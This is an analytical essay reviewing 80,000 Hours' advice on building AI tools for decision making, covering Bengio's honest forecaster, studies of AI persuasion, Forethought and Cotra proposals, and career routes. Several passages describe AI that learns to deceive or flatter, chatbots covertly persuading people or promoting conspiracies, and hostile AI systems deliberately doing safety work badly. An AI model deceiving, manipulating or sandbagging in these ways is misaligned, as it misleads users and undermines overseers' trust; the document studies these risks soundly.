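Developers first train today's language models to predict what a person would write, then reward them for answers that people like. Bengio thinks both steps can teach a model to deceive. His system would learn from much the same text, but with labels that separate what somebody said from the far smaller number of statements known to be true, such as proven theorems and scientific measurements. It would look for the facts that best explain the labeled text and give each one a probability. If thousands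 of people write that the Earth is flat, the best explanation is that many people hold a false belief. A user could then ask how likely it is that the Earth is flat, rather than what someone would say about it.

Training would reward the system only for explaining past data, not for what happens after it makes a prediction, so training would give it no incentive to flatter a minister it was advising. Bengio compares the system to a climate model, which gives the same answer whether or not people do something stupid with it.

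Political forecasts are harder because they can be self-fulfilling. If enough voters believe the system, its prediction of who will win an election could decide the result. Bengio proposes that the system predict what will happen if it publishes a given answer. That makes each forecast accurate, but when two different answers would each come true if published, the system still needs a way to choose between them. He leaves that choice to a guardrail, a part of the system that blocks answers likely to cause harm.

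Bengio says he has mathematical results showing that such a system would be extremely unlikely to pursue harmful goals of its own. The results apply only if developers train the system from scratch under certain conditions, and they don't cover people who use it for harm. He now thinks a dictatorship built on AI is probably more likely than humans losing control of AI, partly because he sees a way to prevent loss of control. An honest forecaster could be very useful to a would-be dictator who removed the guardrail, so Davidson's question of who gets access still matters.

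In his summary of the episode, Wiblin reports criticisms that the method may be less sound in practice than in theory, and that it may come too late to matter because leading models are improving so fast and cost so much to match. LawZero had raised about $35 million from donors and hoped for hundreds of millions from governments, while the big companies were spending hundreds of billions.

Bengio plans to start with a rough version that screens the actions of existing AI systems, which would reduce the risk a little and allow more time. He then hopes to use small models to persuade companies or governments to pay for large ones. He argues that even a 1% chance of catastrophe makes the attempt worthwhile. That is a good reason to try, but it won't make the system arrive sooner. The delay may matter less for advice, because advice only requires predictions and Bengio expects the predictor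 to come before any version that acts on its own. Even then, leaders would probably choose it only if its advice were about as well informed as that of commercial systems.

### How far slanted advice moves people

The best test so far of slow, hidden persuasion is an eight-week experiment with 3,160 people. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave some participants a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Others used an ordinary chatbot, and a third group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for the single open conversation.

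This is evidence against Davidson's picture of assistants gradually winning millions of people over to one side, at least on a policy they already have a view on. It also fits with *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026), which found no evidence of strong AI persuasion in real politics, even though every campaign and intelligence agency can use the technology. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that influence may be harder to achieve in real life than in a study.

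The result is weaker evidence about advice to leaders. The chatbot could address its subject only when it came up, whereas a minister might ask an adviser about the same policy every day. The chatbot also argued against opinions that people already held, but ministers often have to decide things they have never thought about, such as which of two draft treaties is riskier. And an adviser could influence a decision by leaving an option out of a brief, without changing anyone's opinion of that option. However, a minister's staff or rival departments may notice.

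A briefing is in some ways more like the open conversation, because the minister has asked to hear the case. AI is very persuasive in such conversations. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found in four experiments with 6,923 people that AI beat professional canvassers and world championship debaters, mainly because it could supply more information quickly. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and length. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that they outperformed standard campaign advertisements, with Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least.

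People may not notice when an adviser misleads them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had AI argue for or against a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about it. The AI could shift their beliefs substantially in either direction, and those it misled trusted AI more afterwards than those it corrected. This weakens the hope that users will recognise honest AI. But a later correction undid the damage, which supports Shulman's and Davidson's case for having a second, independent source. Telling the model to give only accurate information also made it much worse at promoting conspiracies.

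An accuracy rule wouldn't catch an adviser that misleads by choosing which true facts to mention. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI that only gave people relevant facts and counterarguments weakened their belief in a conspiracy theory by about 12 points, roughly as much as one instructed to persuade them. Warning people that the AI would try to change their minds made no detectable difference. The facts in that study led people towards the truth, but Shulman points out that newspapers can create false impressions from true statements. He suggests testing for this by asking whether an article leaves its readers more or less accurate on questions with known answers. Auditors could test an adviser's briefs in the same way.

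## The problem profile and the career advice

Qureshi's September 2025 profile gives 80,000 Hours' own advice on whether to work on these tools. Its case is that decisions will soon become harder and matter more, that AI tools can improve them, that few people build such tools, and that getting the tools a few months earlier could make a big difference.

### The case for building the tools

Qureshi starts with the poor decisions institutions already make. Governments, for example, ignored climate scientists for decades and rushed into wars they later regretted. Advanced AI would add unfamiliar decisions, such as how to live alongside a large population of capable AI agents whose goals may differ from ours. If MacAskill is right about a century of progress in a decade, institutions would also have far less time for each decision.

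Qureshi thinks AI tools could help because they address common causes of bad decisions. The political scientist James Fearon argues that leaders often go to war, even when a settlement would be better for everyone, because they can't share information or make believable promises. An AI negotiator could test a vast number of possible agreements, and an AI inspector could check that both sides keep the one they choose.

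Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) describes some everyday tools. With "ambient superforecasting", anyone could type a question, as they would into a search engine, and get a probability as good as a superforecaster's. "Community notes for everything" would add context to misleading content wherever it appears, if a large share of readers find the context helpful. The evidence for such tools is uneven. AI forecasters now have a public track record, but Qureshi cites no trial in which an AI negotiator found a deal that people had missed.

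When Qureshi wrote the profile, only a handful of projects were building these tools, while companies were investing billions in general AI agents. Useful inventions can go unused for years. Scientists had proved the technology behind mRNA vaccines by the mid-2000s, but the COVID-19 vaccines didn't arrive until late 2020. They arrived within a year of governments urgently wanting them, so a lack of demand probably explains much of the delay. If these tools are similar, someone who persuades a ministry to want them may achieve more than another engineer would.

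A few months might matter for a protective AI tool, though they rarely matter much for an ordinary product. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), the main source for the profile, explains that when AI advances quickly, a small change in timing can determine whether a tool arrives before or after the danger it addresses. The following example uses invented dates.

| Event | Without extra work | With a five-month speed-up |
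|---|---|---|
| AI models become good enough to inspect data centres | January 2030 | January 2030 |
| Someone finishes a working inspection tool | October 2030 | May 2030 |
| Two countries sign an agreement that relies on the tool | January 2031 | August 2030 |
| A company finishes a dangerous AI system | November 2030 | November 2030 |

The extra work brings the agreement into force three months before the dangerous system instead of two months after it. This only helps because the system arrives between August and January. The extra work would have made no difference if the system had arrived in June 2030, before either possible date for the agreement, or in 2032, after both. If the system were equally likely to arrive in any month of a five-year period, the speed-up would have a 5 in 60 chance of mattering, or about 8%. If people knew that the system would arrive within a particular year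 that includes those five months, the chance would be 5 in 12, or about 42%. This premise is therefore much stronger for people who expect AI to advance very fast.

The example also assumes that the countries need only three months to reach an agreement. If they needed a year, both agreements would come too late, and starting the talks earlier would be more useful.

Forethought expects that extra effort could bring forward the most commercially valuable tools by only a few weeks or months, but might bring forward tools that are less profitable or harder to imagine by many months or even years.

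### Will companies build the tools anyway?

Qureshi accepts that people have less counterfactual impact when they build something companies already want to build. But a project can still make a tool available sooner, and even if a competitor overtakes it, its knowledge or investors may speed up the next one. If people wait for the market, good tools might not arrive until AGI already exists. Builders can also choose tools that few customers would pay for, such as aids to ethical reasoning.

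Choosing neglected tools is the better answer, but it is hard to know which will stay neglected. Qureshi expected companies to build forecasters for financial trading, but saw much less commercial pressure to predict other things. Less than a year later, AI had roughly caught up with superforecasters on questions that included armed conflict, so another general-purpose forecaster would now add little.

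Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* explains why this could happen to other tools. As AI takes over more research and software development, anyone who can pay for enough computing power will be able to build strong tools quickly. It will be harder to get people to trust the right tools, and to find out whether a tool's answers are good when there are no known correct answers to check them against.

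On this view, much of the objection holds for engineering, but there is plenty of other work that more AI labour may not speed up. For example, people could collect human judgments about what makes a decision wise, or record how researchers discuss a problem, so that developers can later train AI on them. Small organisations could also publicly test the tools that richer ones build.

Forethought also warns of "trust lock-in", in which a mediocre or slanted tool becomes popular early and keeps its users by recommending itself over its rivals. It argues that people who worry about this shouldn't stay out of the field, because some tool will have the advantage of being first anyway.

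A more radical possibility is to leave much of the work to AI. Ajeya Cotra discussed this in *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan* (Wiblin, 2026), an interview recorded in October 2025 and released in February 2026. She was then a senior adviser at Coefficient Giving, 80,000 Hours' main funder, and now works at METR, which evaluates AI models.

Cotra proposes that once AI can automate AI research, companies should move as much AI labour as possible from improving AI to protecting people from its effects. The AI systems would work on AI safety and on defences against cyberattacks and pandemics, and would help people find the truth and reach compromises. She thinks superintelligence that nobody can control might arrive only about 12 months after AI research is automated, and would much rather it took ten years or more.

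If this worked, AI might quickly overtake anything that a few hundred people had built by hand. But Cotra gives several reasons in her 80,000 Hours interview why it might not work. AI learns best when it gets quick feedback, so it may be much worse at negotiation or policy design than at programming. Competition may also keep companies from moving much labour to safety, so a company with the AI equivalent of 100,000 very capable people might assign only 100 of them to it. Outside groups may be unable to buy access to the best models or afford the computing power, though a foundation could prepare for high prices by investing in chips or in companies that make them.

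AI systems with hostile goals would also have a reason to do this work badly, because people who think more clearly are more likely to notice that the systems can't be trusted. Qureshi's profile doesn't cover this danger.

Cotra advises working now on whatever AI will be worst at when the time comes. New ideas, such as a US-China treaty to slow AI down, need years to become familiar. Governments also need to start using AI, or regulators will have "horses and buggies" while the companies they regulate have "fast cars". Her advice, like Forethought's article, suggests that preparing institutions and data for the tools now has more counterfactual impact than building most of them.

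### Could the work speed up dangerous AI?

A successful tool could attract more money to AI in general. It could also improve AI's dangerous abilities. Qureshi worries, for example, that work on forecasting could make AI better at planning, which might help it take power from humans.

Qureshi replies that any extra investment would be tiny next to the billions already going into AGI. This is convincing for most projects. The benefits of a single project might be small too, but one more team makes a much bigger difference in a field that has only a few teams.

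Qureshi also recommends choosing safer tools, such as fact-checkers, over tools that rely on strategic planning or persuasion. This is good advice, but it weakens the case for AI forecasters, which are among the profile's main examples. Finnveden's tentative argument that forecasting probably needs different methods from building technology would strengthen that case.

The profile's remaining reply is that much better decisions could be worth speeding up dangerous AI somewhat. That may be true, but Qureshi doesn't say how much of a speedup would be acceptable, so the reply isn't enough to judge whether a particular project is a good idea.

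Qureshi adds that slowing AI down requires agreement from officials or companies, whereas anyone can decide to build a tool. This is an advantage only if the tool is a good idea. If ten groups consider a risky tool and nine decide against it, the tenth can still release it, so Qureshi's advice to get help judging a tool's risks is especially important.

### How much harm could a few people do?

Better forecasts and negotiations would also help people with bad intentions. Qureshi guesses that truly malicious people are uncommon, and that most harmful decisions happen because people misunderstand the situation, don't foresee the consequences or fail to find a better deal. 80,000 Hours gives the examples of companies that pollute rivers and governments that start unnecessary wars.

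But a company that pollutes a river may fully understand the harm it is doing. It saves money while the people downstream live with the pollution. Its managers may not want to hurt anyone, but if they don't care enough to stop, a better forecast might only help them judge how likely they are to get caught. This kind of indifference is probably much more common than malice. A negotiation tool could help if it included the people downstream, but it could also help the company reach a deal with a local official that leaves those people worse off.

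Even if malicious people are rare, the harm they do could outweigh the good everyone else does. Suppose 999 out of 1,000 users each do 1 unit of good with a tool, and the remaining user does 5,000 units of harm. The tool is then harmful overall. Davidson's scenarios, in which a small group seizes a country, involve this kind of harm.

Qureshi also draws on the technology writer Eric Drexler, who argues that people will be more willing to cooperate if they expect AI to make resources abundant. This could make it easier to settle disputes over money, but political power is much harder to share. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, points out that coordination can do harm when only some people can coordinate. For example, shops that agree to raise their prices gain at the expense of customers who can't organise. Qureshi accepts this as a limit on the profile's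 optimism. Forethought adds that AI tools for making binding commitments could help people extort others by making their threats more believable.

Qureshi wants the tools to be widely available and key institutions to be able to use them, so that no one gains a dangerous advantage. Davidson makes a similar case for broad access. Broad access should help people recognise and resist an unfair deal, but it would do less to stop someone who already controls an army. The assumption that most people mean well supports optimism about a typical tool, but it has little bearing on one that could help a few people take power.

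### Three tests for choosing a project

Qureshi recommends projects that the market neglects, that are unlikely to advance dangerous AI capabilities, and that are either hard to misuse or more useful for good purposes than for harmful ones. The table applies these tests to three imaginary projects.

| Project | Neglected by the market? | Unlikely to advance dangerous capabilities? | More useful for good than harm? |
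|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster for financial traders | No | Unclear | Unclear, since the gains go mainly to its owner |
| Public fact-checker | Mostly | Yes | Yes, if outsiders can audit it |
| Negotiation assistant | For treaties, but less so for business deals | Depends on how much it plans and persuades | Yes, if everyone affected is represented |

The trading forecaster does worst. It might still be worth building under Todd's 2024 plan, in which the profits would pay for a public version. But its investors might object to giving away forecasts that make money only while they are secret.

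The fact-checker does best because most people won't pay for corrections, and Qureshi considers it one of the safer tools. Its main risk is trust lock-in. Building a good fact-checker currently takes editorial judgment and expertise, and Forethought thinks responsible organisations tend to have more of both. Once AI can do most of the development, an irresponsible organisation with enough computing power could build one too.

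A negotiation assistant that represents one side would benefit from being persuasive, which is one of the riskier abilities. Forethought's version is a neutral system that uses each side's confidential information to find a deal that suits both, so it has less need to persuade anyone.

A neglected project also has fewer paying customers, so its founders may depend on donors and find it harder to learn whether anyone wants the tool.

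### "Sometimes recommended"

80,000 Hours rates the area "Sometimes recommended". It would like "something like a few hundred particularly thoughtful and entrepreneurial people" to work on it, but tells readers they might do even more good in one of its top priority areas. The field has few job openings and no well-tested career paths, and Qureshi expects some of the work to achieve very little or even do harm. If the first few hundred people find the field promising, they could make it easier for others to join.

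Qureshi acknowledges that this may be too cautious, since the Forethought writers are more optimistic. They think that about 30% of people working on existential risks (those that could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's future) should focus on accelerating beneficial AI applications now. They think more than half could reasonably do so later.

The two recommendations are closer than they look. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that about 1,000 people work on keeping AI under human control, and 30% of 1,000 would also be a few hundred. The existential risk field is larger, but Forethought's 30% also includes people who use AI to automate safety research or detect new diseases, work that Qureshi's profile leaves to other profiles. Forethought's suggestion of more than half differs more clearly from the profile's recommendation.

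In June 2026 the 80,000 Hours website listed "AI-enhanced decision making" under "Emerging priorities", alongside topics such as space governance and the moral status of digital minds. A separate list, "Core problems", included power-seeking AI, extreme power concentration and engineered pandemics. The archive has eight items on AI-enhanced decision making and 44 on engineered pandemics. But the number of items is a poor guide to priority, because there are only 15 on power-seeking AI, one of 80,000 Hours' highest-ranked problems.

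Three months before the profile came out, 80,000 Hours removed the general problem of institutional decision making from its list. *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) explained that improving such decision making was a way of solving other problems, and that listing it beside them caused confusion. The same is true of AI tools for decision making, but the site lists them as a problem of their own.

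### Ways into the field

People can join a project that builds the tools or start one. Besides engineers, such projects need people to run the organisation, find out what officials need and show them what a tool can do. Qureshi advises potential founders to get to know people in AI safety first and to discuss specific ideas with them.

Others could design benchmarks for the abilities that would most improve decisions, or collect training data, such as records of past mistakes in forecasting and negotiation. They could also work on privacy and security problems that keep institutions from using the tools, or help those institutions fit the tools into their procedures and train their staff. People who aren't ready for any of this can gain experience at a technology company, become experts in a field such as diplomacy, or join a government agency that might use the tools later.

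80,000 Hours gives the example of Jungwon Byun, who worked in financial services and then, in 2019, co-founded Ought, a research lab for improving reasoning. Ought launched Elicit, an AI research assistant. Elicit is now a separate company, and Byun is its chief operating officer. 80,000 Hours reports that she has helped millions of researchers.

Byun's career shows that someone without a research background can help create a widely used tool, but one success is weak evidence about a new founder's chances. She also started years before ChatGPT, when there was much less competition. 80,000 Hours says its website and podcast helped her learn about AI risk quickly, but doesn't say that they led her to co-found Ought. Elicit also has a commercial market, so its popularity doesn't show that a tool the market neglects could attract as many users.

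### Todd's advice in 2026

Todd's recent work doesn't change the rating. Qureshi (2026) interviewed him in May about his new careers book, *80,000 Hours*. He said that losing control of AI was probably still the most important and neglected risk, and also discussed concentration of power and engineered pandemics. His examples of emerging challenges were AI sentience, space governance and the gradual loss of human influence. He didn't include the AI tools he had promoted as a startup idea two years earlier. Todd's *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, adapted from a chapter of the book, also gives more attention to loss of control and power concentration than to other risks from AI.

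Todd strengthens the profile's claim that people without technical training can contribute. In surveys by 80,000 Hours, many organisations said their greatest shortages included people to handle operations, such as management, hiring and accounting. He thinks many people could move into such roles within a few months.

Todd's advice on timing could affect which route someone chooses. He describes several possible futures, from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades, and advises people to consider both how urgent the risks are and how much influence they have at their career stage. If AGI arrives by 2029, a student who plans to spend five years becoming an expert in diplomacy will be too late, but an official already in a foreign ministry could start introducing the tools now. If AGI takes longer, the student's training could be very useful. Todd doesn't think everyone needs to plan for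 the shortest timeline.
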